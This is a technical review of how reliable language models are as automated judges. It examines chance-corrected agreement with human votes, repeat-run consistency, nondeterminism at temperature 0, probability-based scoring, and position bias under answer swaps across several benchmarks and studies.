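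With chance agreement at one third, a κ of 0.511 means that Gemini and the human label matched on 0.511 × 2/3 + 1/3, or 67%, of all pairs. Including ties therefore lowers agreement by 17.5 points, from 85% to 67%. Correcting for chance lowers it by another 16.3 points, so ties and chance each account for about half of the gap between the 85% agreement and the κ.

The split changes slightly if ties are less common than wins. The published figures would also fit a judge that never answers "tie" and voters who choose it on about 16% of pairs. Chance agreement would then be 42%, and ties would account for 13 of the 34 points. In the 2023 data, about a third of the comparisons between two people's votes included at least one tie, so ties made up between 17% and 34% of those votes. Ties therefore probably account for 13 to 18 points of Gemini's gap.

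Chance agreement is lower with the three labels on MT-Bench than with the two on the other benchmarks, so correcting for it should lower an equally accurate judge's score less on MT-Bench. If the labels are balanced, the score should fall by half the judge's error rate with three labels and by the full error rate with two. Norman and colleagues found the opposite. The average gap between uncorrected and corrected agreement was 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, which they attributed to the balance of the labels. A better explanation is that only MT-Bench has human ties to leave out, and that most judges make few errors on RewardBench.

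The JudgeBench results also contain a discrepancy that changes which judge ranks first. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower κ (0.841 against 0.875). Unbalanced labels can't explain this, because two judges that are right this often use each label at almost the same rate. Their chance agreement is therefore almost the same, and the one with higher raw agreement should have the higher κ. Perhaps the κ calculation includes replies that raw agreement leaves out, such as ties declared by the judge.

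Some researchers avoid κ when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, a 2026 paper whose validation pairs are deliberately unbalanced, reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) calculates chance agreement as if raters used every label equally often. This keeps the score from falling sharply when labels are unbalanced, but it also gives a high score to a judge that always chooses the common label. If one of two labels is right 95% of the time, a judge that always gives that label scores 0.90 on PABAK and zero on κ.

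### Why judges change rank between benchmarks

Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4o each rank ten places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranks twelve places higher. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks. Norman and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.6 is too, but it is fourth on RewardBench in their table.

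Part of the movement in rank is noise, because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are close together. Llama, in 5th place, is only 0.035 above MiniMax, in 17th. With 2,391 pairs, the standard error of a single κ is about 0.014. The differences between judges are somewhat more certain than this suggests because all the judges are compared on the same pairs, but many of the middle places could still change with a different sample of questions. The study gives no margins of error. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so its standard error is larger, about 0.04, but the judges' scores there span a range of 0.60.

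JudgeBench and RewardBench, which label one answer as right or better, rank judges similarly, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.89 calculated from the published ranks. The ranking from MT-Bench, which is built from people's votes, agrees less with theirs, with a ρ of 0.50 in each case. Noise on MT-Bench could explain the difference, but it could also arise because choosing the answer people prefer and choosing the correct answer are partly separate skills.

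A judge can often guess which answer people will like from its tone, detail and layout, but it may have to solve the problem to tell whether an answer is correct. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. It could solve some of the questions on its own but went wrong after reading the mistakes in the answers. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the number of failures to 6, and giving it a solution it had written separately reduced the number to 3.

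The 2026 study's limits on reasoning may therefore have affected how the models ranked on JudgeBench. The two reasoning models with no listed restriction, MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-oss 120B, rose twelve and six places there, while DeepSeek V3.2, which ran with reasoning turned off, fell ten. But Claude Opus 4.6 came first without extended reasoning, so differences in these settings explain at most part of the order.

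Newer judges also show clear improvement on JudgeBench but almost none on MT-Bench. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, κ was 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, and 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. *JudgeBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported that a GPT-4o judge chose the correct answer 57% of the time, even though its prompt told it to write its own answer first. Norman and colleagues measured 67% for GPT-4o with a different prompt and procedure, and 96% for the best judges of early 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best agreement on MT-Bench without ties stayed about the same, at 85% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 85.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest of the 21 judges.

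### The highest score a judge can reach

Agreement scores on MT-Bench may have stopped rising because the voters disagree with one another. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of people prefer answer A. A judge that always picks A will match a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, and no judge can do better. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). As Zheng and colleagues point out, a judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other by giving the majority view. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, compared with 81% between two people, but this doesn't show that it is a better judge than a person.

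The researchers estimated the upper limit on agreement by checking how often a voter agreed with the majority of voters on the same pair. For the opening questions, this was 90% without ties and 81% with them. These limits are too high, because each voter helps to form the majority. When two people voted on a pair and disagreed, there was no majority, and the researchers counted half an agreement. With two voters per pair, the limit is halfway between human-human agreement and 100%. That gives 90.5% and 81.5%, almost exactly the published figures, so those figures add little information about how people would vote if more of them saw each pair.

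How often people agree with each other limits how often any judge could match a new voter. With 81% agreement between people, the best possible judge would match a new voter between 81% and 89% of the time. The low end applies if everyone agrees on 62% of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest, and the high end applies if every pair divides people 89 to 11. GPT-4 reached 85%, so it could have gained at most about four points, and perhaps none. This estimate is rough because GPT-4's figure excludes the pairs it judged to be ties.

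With ties included, people agree with each other 63% of the time, which puts the highest agreement a judge could reach with their votes between 63% and 78%. If chance agreement is a third, that corresponds to a κ between 0.45 and 0.67. Norman and colleagues describe a κ near 0.48 as moderate and warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. By the same conversion, however, two people on MT-Bench have a κ of about 0.45 on the opening questions and 0.51 on the follow-ups. The 2026 judges are therefore close to the human level, and they could not have reached a κ above 0.8 on these votes. The best judges do exceed 0.8 on JudgeBench, where the labels don't depend on taste.

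More votes per pair would narrow the range, but Haldar and Hockenmaier found that only 761 of MT-Bench's roughly 2,400 comparisons have two or more human votes, while the rest have one or none. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, addresses the problem more directly by calculating how reliable a single human grader and the graders' average are, then comparing the judge's agreement with those figures.

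### Whether matching people is enough

The argument for accepting a judge at the human level is that if it agrees with other people as often as the person it replaces would, the study should be no less accurate. Human raters would themselves fail a stricter standard. BenGER's main criterion, the alt-test, follows this reasoning. It leaves out each human grader in turn and checks whether the judge matches the remaining graders about as well as the omitted one did.

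The argument weakens when a study uses thousands of verdicts, because a single judge applies the same biases to every pair. Suppose that individual people and a judge each disagree with the majority on 15% of pairs. If the people's errors are unrelated, a majority vote among three people will correct most of them, but if the judge's errors all favour longer answers, collecting more of its verdicts will repeat them.

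Agreement between humans can also be a very low standard. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people scored model answers about European Court of Human Rights cases, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.09 to 0.14. A judge could match that figure and still barely predict any one person's scores. Three model judges agreed with each other much more closely, with an α of 0.41, but their scores followed a different pattern from the human scores.

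A deeper objection is that some pairs have no single right verdict. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between asking a rater to choose one option and asking for every option the rater considers reasonable (a response set). Suppose everyone who reads two similar answers thinks both "A is better" and "tie" are reasonable, but votes for A because the instructions discourage ties. A judge that answers "tie", which everyone would accept, then gets no credit, the same as a judge that answers "B", which nobody would accept.

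MT-Bench's instructions asked human voters to use the tie button sparingly, but GPT-4's prompt offered a tie without discouraging it. Some of the disagreement in the columns that include ties may therefore come from the different instructions rather than the answers.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments, one at a time. The human raters' options included "toxic", "not toxic" and "hard to say", but the study combined the last two. The researchers could not know what share of the people who chose either of these would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several percentages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always agreed most with the majority vote. If none of those people would have accepted "toxic", Claude was also better than Mistral Small at deciding which comments to remove, matching human decisions on 61% of comments,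 compared with 6% for Mistral. If 30% would have accepted it, Claude matched 55% and Mistral 84%, so choosing Claude would mean using a judge that does 34% worse than the best one available.

The example shows that ordinary agreement can select the wrong judge. It can't show how often this happens, because the result depends on an assumed number. The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a largest loss of 31%.

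Collecting more votes of the usual kind would solve only part of the problem. In the paper's simulations, a decision based on one rating differed from the whole population's on 30% of items, and going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. But the paper also proves that a rater's single choice cannot reveal all the answers they find reasonable, unless the options cover every combination of answers that a rater might find reasonable. The MT-Bench votes record one choice per voter, so they cannot show which of GPT-4's differing choices people would have accepted.

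## Asking the same judge the same question again

Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with human votes using one verdict per pair. If a judge would have chosen differently on another run, its agreement with a person is partly luck. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how often this happens by giving three openly available models the same prompts three times.

### Three runs of the same prompt

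The judges were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model, R1. All three ran at temperature 0.6, a setting that leaves some randomness in the choice of words. On MT-Bench, they chose between two conversations or called a tie. On the SummaC benchmark, they decided whether each summary was factually consistent with its source.

In the table, α is Krippendorff's α across a judge's own three runs. The last three columns give the balanced accuracy of the judge's SummaC verdicts, measured against human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%.

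| Judge | α, MT-Bench | α, SummaC | Single run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

No judge reached an α of 0.8 on either benchmark. Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the MT-Bench items. At least one run differed on the other 38.7%, so two runs disagreed on at least 26% of all items on average. Llama's α on SummaC was lower still, at 0.33. If Llama used both labels equally often, two of its runs agreed on about 66% of summaries, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

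Repeat consistency also depended on what the judges assessed. On SummEval, where they scored summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly steady on coherence and factual consistency but very unsteady on fluency. The statistic may explain part of this difference, since α, like κ, can be low despite high raw agreement if nearly all the summaries get the same score.

A majority vote over the three runs matched the human labels 1.2 to 2.5 points better than a typical single run did. Turning off sampling, which has the same effect as temperature 0, scored 0.2 to 0.7 points worse than a typical single run, a difference no larger than the standard deviation between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that consistency trades off against accuracy. The safer conclusion is that a judge without sampling is about as accurate as one ordinary run and repeats the same mistakes every time.

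Turning off sampling does not always produce a judge's most common verdict. Suppose a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, and the explanation can begin in three ways. One has a 40% probability and leads to "consistent". The other two have a 30% probability each and lead to "inconsistent". Without sampling, the judge always begins in the most likely way and answers "consistent", although 60% of its sampled runs would end in "inconsistent". A majority vote over sampled runs tends towards the more common verdict.

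This can't happen if the judge replies with only the label, because its most likely label is then also its most common one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 normally reason before they answer. The prompt asked for a single number, so if Llama gave only that, voting's three-point advantage over no sampling was probably luck.

### Fifty runs on closely matched answers

Three runs show that a judge's verdicts change, but give only a rough idea of how often the verdict on any one pair changes. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge each of 29 pairs 50 times at temperature 1. Each pair contained one answer by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o, on tasks such as writing, coding and maths.

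The study's main measure is the flip rate, the share of trials in which the judge doesn't give its most common verdict. If a judge chooses answer A 36 times, answer B 10 times and a tie 4 times, its flip rate is 14/50, or 28%.

| Flip rate over 29 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median | 4% | 6% |
| Highest | 46% | 56% |
| Pairs above 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Pairs that never flipped | 11 | 14 |

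The counts in the last row come from the paper's pair-by-pair results. Its summary gives 8 and 10 instead, but the other rows match.

Few pairs were near the mean of about 14%. On half of the pairs, the judges almost always gave the same verdict, but on 28% they departed from their usual verdict more than a fifth of the time. Yagubyan reports more instability on coding, writing and reasoning than on factual questions, but with two to four pairs per category, the differences were not statistically significant.

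The two judges' verdicts were also unstable on different pairs. Only two pairs are among the eight least stable for both judges, about as many as chance would produce. An unstable verdict therefore doesn't simply mean that two answers are equally good, since the other judge often consistently preferred one of them. Yagubyan reports flip rates of 2.9% for 14 easy pairs and 23.6% for 15 hard ones, but used the flip rates to sort the pairs, so the gap doesn't show what makes a pair hard.

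A flip rate can understate how often two runs of the same judge disagree, because it compares each run with the most common verdict, not with another run. If a judge splits 60 to 40 between two answers, its flip rate is 40%, but two of its runs disagree 48% of the time. Yagubyan uses the flip rate to say that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun. Based on the results for each pair, two runs of either judge would disagree on at least 18% of pairs, which is closer to one in five.

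The flip rate can be at most 50% with two possible verdicts and 67% with three. Yagubyan calls the 56% result worse than a fair coin, but the judge could also answer "tie", so it was still more consistent than a random choice among the three verdicts. The flip rate also depends on the number of trials. A judge that tossed a coin between two verdicts would have an average flip rate of 25% over three trials, 38% over ten and 44% over fifty, because chance gives the more common verdict a larger share when there are fewer trials.

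Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers in each trial, so the 50 prompts for a pair were not identical. A judge with no randomness that always chose the first-shown answer for a pair would pick each answer about half the time and have a flip rate near 50%. The published rates therefore mix run-to-run noise with position bias, and the paper doesn't report the verdicts separately for each order. It also uses "A" both for GPT-4o-mini's answer and for the answer shown first, so it's unclear what a steady run of "A" verdicts means.

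Yagubyan also made the test deliberately hard by pairing answers that were both good. The judges' average scores for them were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Judges should flip less often on a benchmark with clearer winners.

The judges' scores varied between runs too. When they scored a single answer 50 times, the standard deviation was about 0.6 points on the 10-point scale. Yagubyan reports the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs. It was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are low partly because the answers were so similar. If the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise stayed the same, the correlation would be 4/(4 + 0.36), or 0.92.

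### How many votes are enough

If a judge's verdict varies between runs, the obvious remedy is to run it several times and take the majority. How well this works depends on how strongly the judge leans. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the runs are independent, and each returns the judge's usual verdict with probability p. A majority of three recovers that verdict if all three runs return it or exactly two do:

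P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384, or about 0.90. The same reasoning for larger numbers of votes gives the following probabilities.

| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | >0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

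The more evenly a judge's verdicts are split, the more votes it takes to recover its usual verdict by majority. If the judge gives that verdict 60% of the time, it takes about 65 votes to recover it with a probability of 95%.

Yagubyan estimated how many votes are needed by drawing random samples of the 50 trials and checking how often the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. One trial matched 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90% and eleven trials 95%. If every pair had the average flip rate of 13.6%, three votes would have reached 95%. It took eleven because the flips are concentrated in a few pairs. One vote is enough for the stable pairs, but even eleven often miss the majority when the judge is almost evenly split. Applying the binomial calculation to each pair's flip rate gives about 94% for eleven votes, close to Yagubyan's 95%.

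The figure of eleven therefore depends on this mix of pairs. For the 15 pairs that Yagubyan classed as hard, 15 votes reached 90%, and 50 votes were not enough for 95%. (The abstract gives 15 votes for 95%, which doesn't match the paper's results.) Yagubyan suggests running every comparison five to ten times, then adding 20 to 50 runs where the verdict is still in doubt. Even then, a majority of 28 to 22 shows at most a slight preference, and recording it as a plain win loses information.

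### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Voting requires asking the judge each question several times, so many researchers set the temperature to 0 instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every candidate token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Lowering T makes the most likely tokens even more likely. If a judge at temperature 1 answers "A" with a probability of 60% and "B" with 40%, it answers "A" 66% of the time at 0.6, 88% of the time at 0.2, and always at 0.

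Changing the settings can therefore make a judge look much more consistent even when the scores behind its verdicts stay the same. This also makes it hard to compare Haldar and Hockenmaier's results at 0.6 with Yagubyan's at 1.

When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature 0, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 pairs, and it split five to five on one of them. Yagubyan attributes this to small variations in how OpenAI's servers run the model. If the order of the answers still varied, position bias could also be a cause, because a judge that always chose the first answer would produce an even split. The drop from temperature 1 is slightly exaggerated because flip rates come out lower over ten trials than over fifty.

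The servers do introduce variation, which begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server doesn't always add numbers in the same order, because it processes requests from many users in batches, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that identical requests get different replies at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be fully repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which batch a request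 joins. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random draws, not the rounding.

These differences are tiny and matter only when the two highest-scoring tokens have nearly equal scores. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with fixed seeds over thousands of replies and found that divergences were rare and clustered at a few positions in the text. But one changed token early in a judge's explanation can change the rest of it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists model judging among the practices that rely on the false assumption that output at temperature 0 is reproducible.

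Software can remove the variation by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's version of this gave identical output in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but cut the amount of text the server could produce by about 61.5%. A later version reduced the loss to about 34%. Researchers who run their own judge can choose to accept the slowdown, but the provider of a commercial service makes that choice for its users.

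### Using the probabilities instead of the verdict

Even if a judge gives the same verdict every time, its replies don't show how close the decision was. At temperature 0, a judge that favours a verdict by 51 to 49 gives the same reply as one that favours it by 99 to 1. If the provider returns the probabilities of the possible verdicts, a researcher can use them to measure the margin directly.

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of turning the probabilities a judge assigns to each possible score into a single score. The first takes the most likely score (the mode), which is what a judge returns at temperature 0. The second averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities (the mean). The mean matched the labels better in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and test set.

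Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of giving one answer an 8 and a 40% chance of giving it a 7, and a 60% chance of giving another answer an 8 and a 40% chance of giving it a 9. The two answers tie if they are ranked by their most likely score (the mode), which is 8 for both, but the second ranks higher by mean score, 8.4 to 7.6.

Breaking such ties accounts for most of the gain in at least one of their tests. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time without explaining itself, the mode was 84% accurate and the mean 88%. On the 17% of pairs that tied under the mode, the mean was higher for the better answer 72% of the time. A tie counts as half a point, so replacing 0.5 with 0.72 on those pairs adds 3.7 percentage points, nearly the whole difference.

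The mean can also help when a judge sees a pair in both orders. If the judge favours answer A with a probability of 90% in one order and answer B with 55% in the other, counting the two verdicts gives a tie. Averaging A's probabilities, 90% and 45%, gives 67.5%, which favours A.

Asking the judge to explain itself first makes the probabilities less informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average spread of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.103 when it scored immediately and 0.039 when it reasoned first. Wang and colleagues suggest that once the model has produced one line of reasoning, the score follows almost automatically. The uncertainty is then about which reasoning the model produces, and only repeated runs can show it. When the mean was used as the score, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 scoring tests. But small models that had to choose between two answers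 usually did much better with an explanation.

### How often people repeat their own judgments

A judge whose verdict changes on a quarter of pairs may still be as consistent as a person, since people change their minds too. Yagubyan compares the judges' 86% consistency with the 81% agreement between human voters on MT-Bench, but these figures measure different things. The 86% is how often a run matches the same judge's usual verdict, while the 81% is how often two different people agree. A fair comparison would use how often one person votes the same way twice, but MT-Bench has no repeated votes.

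Studies of other tasks give a rough idea of how consistently people repeat their judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two model responses were and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and were never more than one point off. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts who twice tagged errors in AI-written audio descriptions of video clips were less consistent. For the Italian descriptions, κ between an expert's two passes ranged from 0.19 for missing names to 0.66 for English phrasing.

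People can also shift their standards over time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored how subjective a set of texts was, including texts on which they had first disagreed strongly. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more closely than either person's new scores correlated with their own old ones. Memory can make scores more consistent, because someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it. To measure how well people agreed with themselves when rating translations, *Error Span Annotation* (2024) had them rate the same documents again after two months. A model judge has no access to earlier runs unless someone includes them in its prompt.

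In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person and GPT-4o each sorted the same news texts by topic twice. GPT-4o was more consistent, with an α of about 0.93 compared with about 0.80 for the person. However, the comparison included only one human annotator, and sorting news by topic is more clear-cut than judging which answer is better.

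*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) compared people and models on a task closer to judging quality, using about 27,800 reviews each from human reviewers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The reviews were of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Each review scored a paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10. For each group of reviewers, Kitch and Shah found the rule that best predicted the overall rating from the three scores, requiring only that a higher score never lower the predicted rating. They then measured each rule's average squared error.

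The error was 1.25 for people, 1.14 for Llama and 0.32 for GPT-4o. That is a typical deviation of about 1.1 rating points for people and 0.6 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was therefore much more regular than people in how it turned the three scores into a rating, while Llama was only slightly more regular.

This does not show that GPT-4o would give the same paper the same rating twice, because no reviewer, human or model, reviewed a paper again under the same conditions. The human figure also pools thousands of reviews by different people, who may weigh soundness and contribution differently even if each is consistent, whereas all of GPT-4o's reviews come from one model. A narrow range of ratings also lowers the error, since a reviewer who gave every paper a 6 would have an error of zero. A fairer test would have individual reviewers and the model rate the same papers twice.

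### When a stable verdict is wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two judges and found that the more consistent one was less accurate. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and nine people also scored them.

| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with people | Average error | Average overscoring |
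|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.28 | 27.7 points | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.34 | 18.6 points | 9.5 points |

The nine people's scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, which is unusually high for ratings of open-ended text, so human disagreement can't explain the poor match. Tiwari doesn't give the judges' temperature, so their high consistency may partly reflect a low setting. Llama's main fault was scoring too high, and a judge with that bias produces the same high scores when rerun.

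Majority voting has the same limitation, because it recovers the judge's usual verdict whether or not that verdict is right. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict 80% of the time on 70 of 100 pairs, and 20% of the time on the other 30. On average, a single run is right on 62 pairs and a majority of three on about 66. More votes can't raise the average above 70, because they make the wrong verdict more likely on the other 30 pairs. With eleven votes, the judge would get almost all of those 30 wrong.

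## Changing the order of the answers or the form of the question

To find faults that the prompt itself causes, researchers change something that should make no difference, such as which answer comes first, and check whether the model's verdict changes. Running the same prompt again can't reveal these faults, because every run has the same layout.

An early paper, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, documented position bias and other faults in model judges. It proposed judging each pair in both orders to correct the bias. Yagubyan notes that Wang and colleagues ran one trial per condition, which makes it hard to tell an effect of order from noise. Norman and colleagues cite Wang's paper and a later one as evidence that verdicts changed on 25% to 50% of pairs when the order was swapped.

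### Position bias and the position flip rate

A swap test measures the position flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers are swapped, and position bias, which is how far the first-shown answers' share of wins is from one half. The position flip rate is different from Yagubyan's flip rate, which comes from repeated trials.

Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of answers in both orders, with no ties, and gives 20 verdicts. On seven pairs the same answer wins in both orders, so first-shown answers win 7 of those 14 verdicts. On the other three pairs the winner changes with the order, so the position flip rate is 30%. If the judge picks the first-shown answer both times on all three, first-shown answers win 13 of the 20 verdicts, or 65%, and position bias is 0.15. If the judge does so on two of them and picks the second-shown answer both times on the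 third, first-shown answers win 11 of the 20, or 55%, and position bias is 0.05.

Position bias is half the difference between the share of pairs in which the first-shown answer wins in both orders and the share in which the second-shown answer does. Without ties, it can't be more than half the position flip rate.

### What a swap shows that a repeat does not

Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench for all 21 of their judges. They also tested 17 of the judges on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench by repeating each prompt three to five times at temperature 0 and by swapping the order of the answers. Eight of the 17 appear below.

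| Judge | MT-Bench, changed on a repeat | MT-Bench, changed on a swap | Position bias | JudgeBench, changed on a repeat | JudgeBench, changed on a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 0.192 | 2.1% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 0.125 | 8.5% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.1% | 12.7% | 0.047 | 10.4% | 38.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 0.020 | 12.2% | 15.6% |
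| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.4% | 8.8% | 0.094 | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.3% | 9.5% | 0.004 | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 0.004 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 3.5% | 0.038 | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The two repeat columns show one minus the paper's figure for repeat consistency, which is 0.992 for Qwen on MT-Bench. The paper labels that figure Krippendorff's α, but it behaves like plain agreement between pairs of runs. When one of three runs differs from the other two, the average match with the majority falls by a third and agreement between pairs falls by two thirds. The published figures show this one-to-two ratio for all ten judges run three times, whereas α would fall further.

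Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, but swapping the order of the answers changed nearly a fifth of its verdicts on MT-Bench and more than a third on JudgeBench. Each JudgeBench pair has one correct answer, so whenever Qwen changed its choice of winner, it was wrong in one of the two orders. Even if it had judged every other pair correctly, its average accuracy across the two orders could have been at most 82%.

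Norman and colleagues call this combination the "consistency-bias paradox". It arises because the order pushes the verdict the same way on every repeat.

For Claude Opus 4.6, swapping the answers changed about as many verdicts as repeating the same order did on both benchmarks, so there is no sign that order affected it. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict after a swap nearly as often as Qwen did, but it would have changed 11% of its verdicts on a plain repeat, so noise could account for more than half of its flips. This assumes that the published flip rates compare one run in each order. More runs in the same order would help MiniMax but not Qwen.

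Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias, 0.002, but it was not among the 17 judges with a position flip rate. It could have preferred the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, so that the two preferences cancelled out. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) found that their three judges, which they do not name, did favour earlier candidates on some pairs and later ones on others within the same dataset.

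Ties probably also distort the published position biases. Nine of the 17 judges have a position bias above half their flip rate, which is impossible without ties. DeepSeek V3.2 has the third-highest bias of the 21 judges, although a swap changed its MT-Bench verdicts only slightly more often than a repeat did. The most likely explanation is that the formula counts a tie as a loss for the first-shown answer. If so, a judge that had no position preference but called a tie in 20% of its verdicts would pick the first-shown answer in 40% of them and get a bias of 0.10. The paper doesn't say how the formula treats ties. Qwen's 0.192 may therefore overstate its preference for a position, and the jump from 0.8% to 18.9% is better evidence that order affects its verdicts.

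Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge run it at least three times and test it with the answers in both orders. If its repeat consistency is above 0.95, they would call it reliable only if its position bias is also below 0.10. MiniMax M2.7 would easily meet that bias limit, yet it changes its verdict on 18% of pairs when the order is swapped, so the position flip rate should be checked too.

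Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the answer in first position, with a majority verdict of "A" on 21 of 29 pairs. But Yagubyan acknowledges that "A" also marked GPT-4o-mini's own answers, so the judge may have preferred those instead.

### Reshuffling a whole list

A list has many possible orders, so one swap is not enough to test whether order affects the ranking. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) shuffled each list 20 times. The models ranked films and books, not answers to a question, for a user whose past choices appeared in the prompt, but the method would work for any list of candidates.

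The experiments tested three small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on lists of 25 items. Each ranking was read from the probabilities that the model assigned to the items' labels, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking. Any difference between two rankings of a list therefore came from shuffling its items.

For every pair of items, Bito and colleagues recorded the share of shuffles in which one ranked above the other. They then found the single order that best fitted these shares and calculated the share of shuffles that contradicted it on each pair. They call the average of these results "global preference inconsistency". If, over ten shuffles, A ranks above B nine times, B above C eight times and A above C seven times, the best order is A, B, C. It conflicts with 10%, 20% and 30% of the rankings on the three pairs, so the inconsistency is 0.20.

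With one pass per list, it was between 0.10 and 0.14 across the three models and two datasets. Kendall's τ between the rankings from two shuffles of the same 25 items averaged 0.58 to 0.70, which means that the model reversed 15% to 21% of the pairs.

The inconsistency score does not distinguish closely split preferences from contradictory ones, and most of it comes from how evenly each pair is split. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in 60% of shuffles each, the preferences fit the order A, B, C, yet the score is 0.40. If C beats A in 60% of shuffles instead, the preferences form a cycle, but the score rises only to 0.47.

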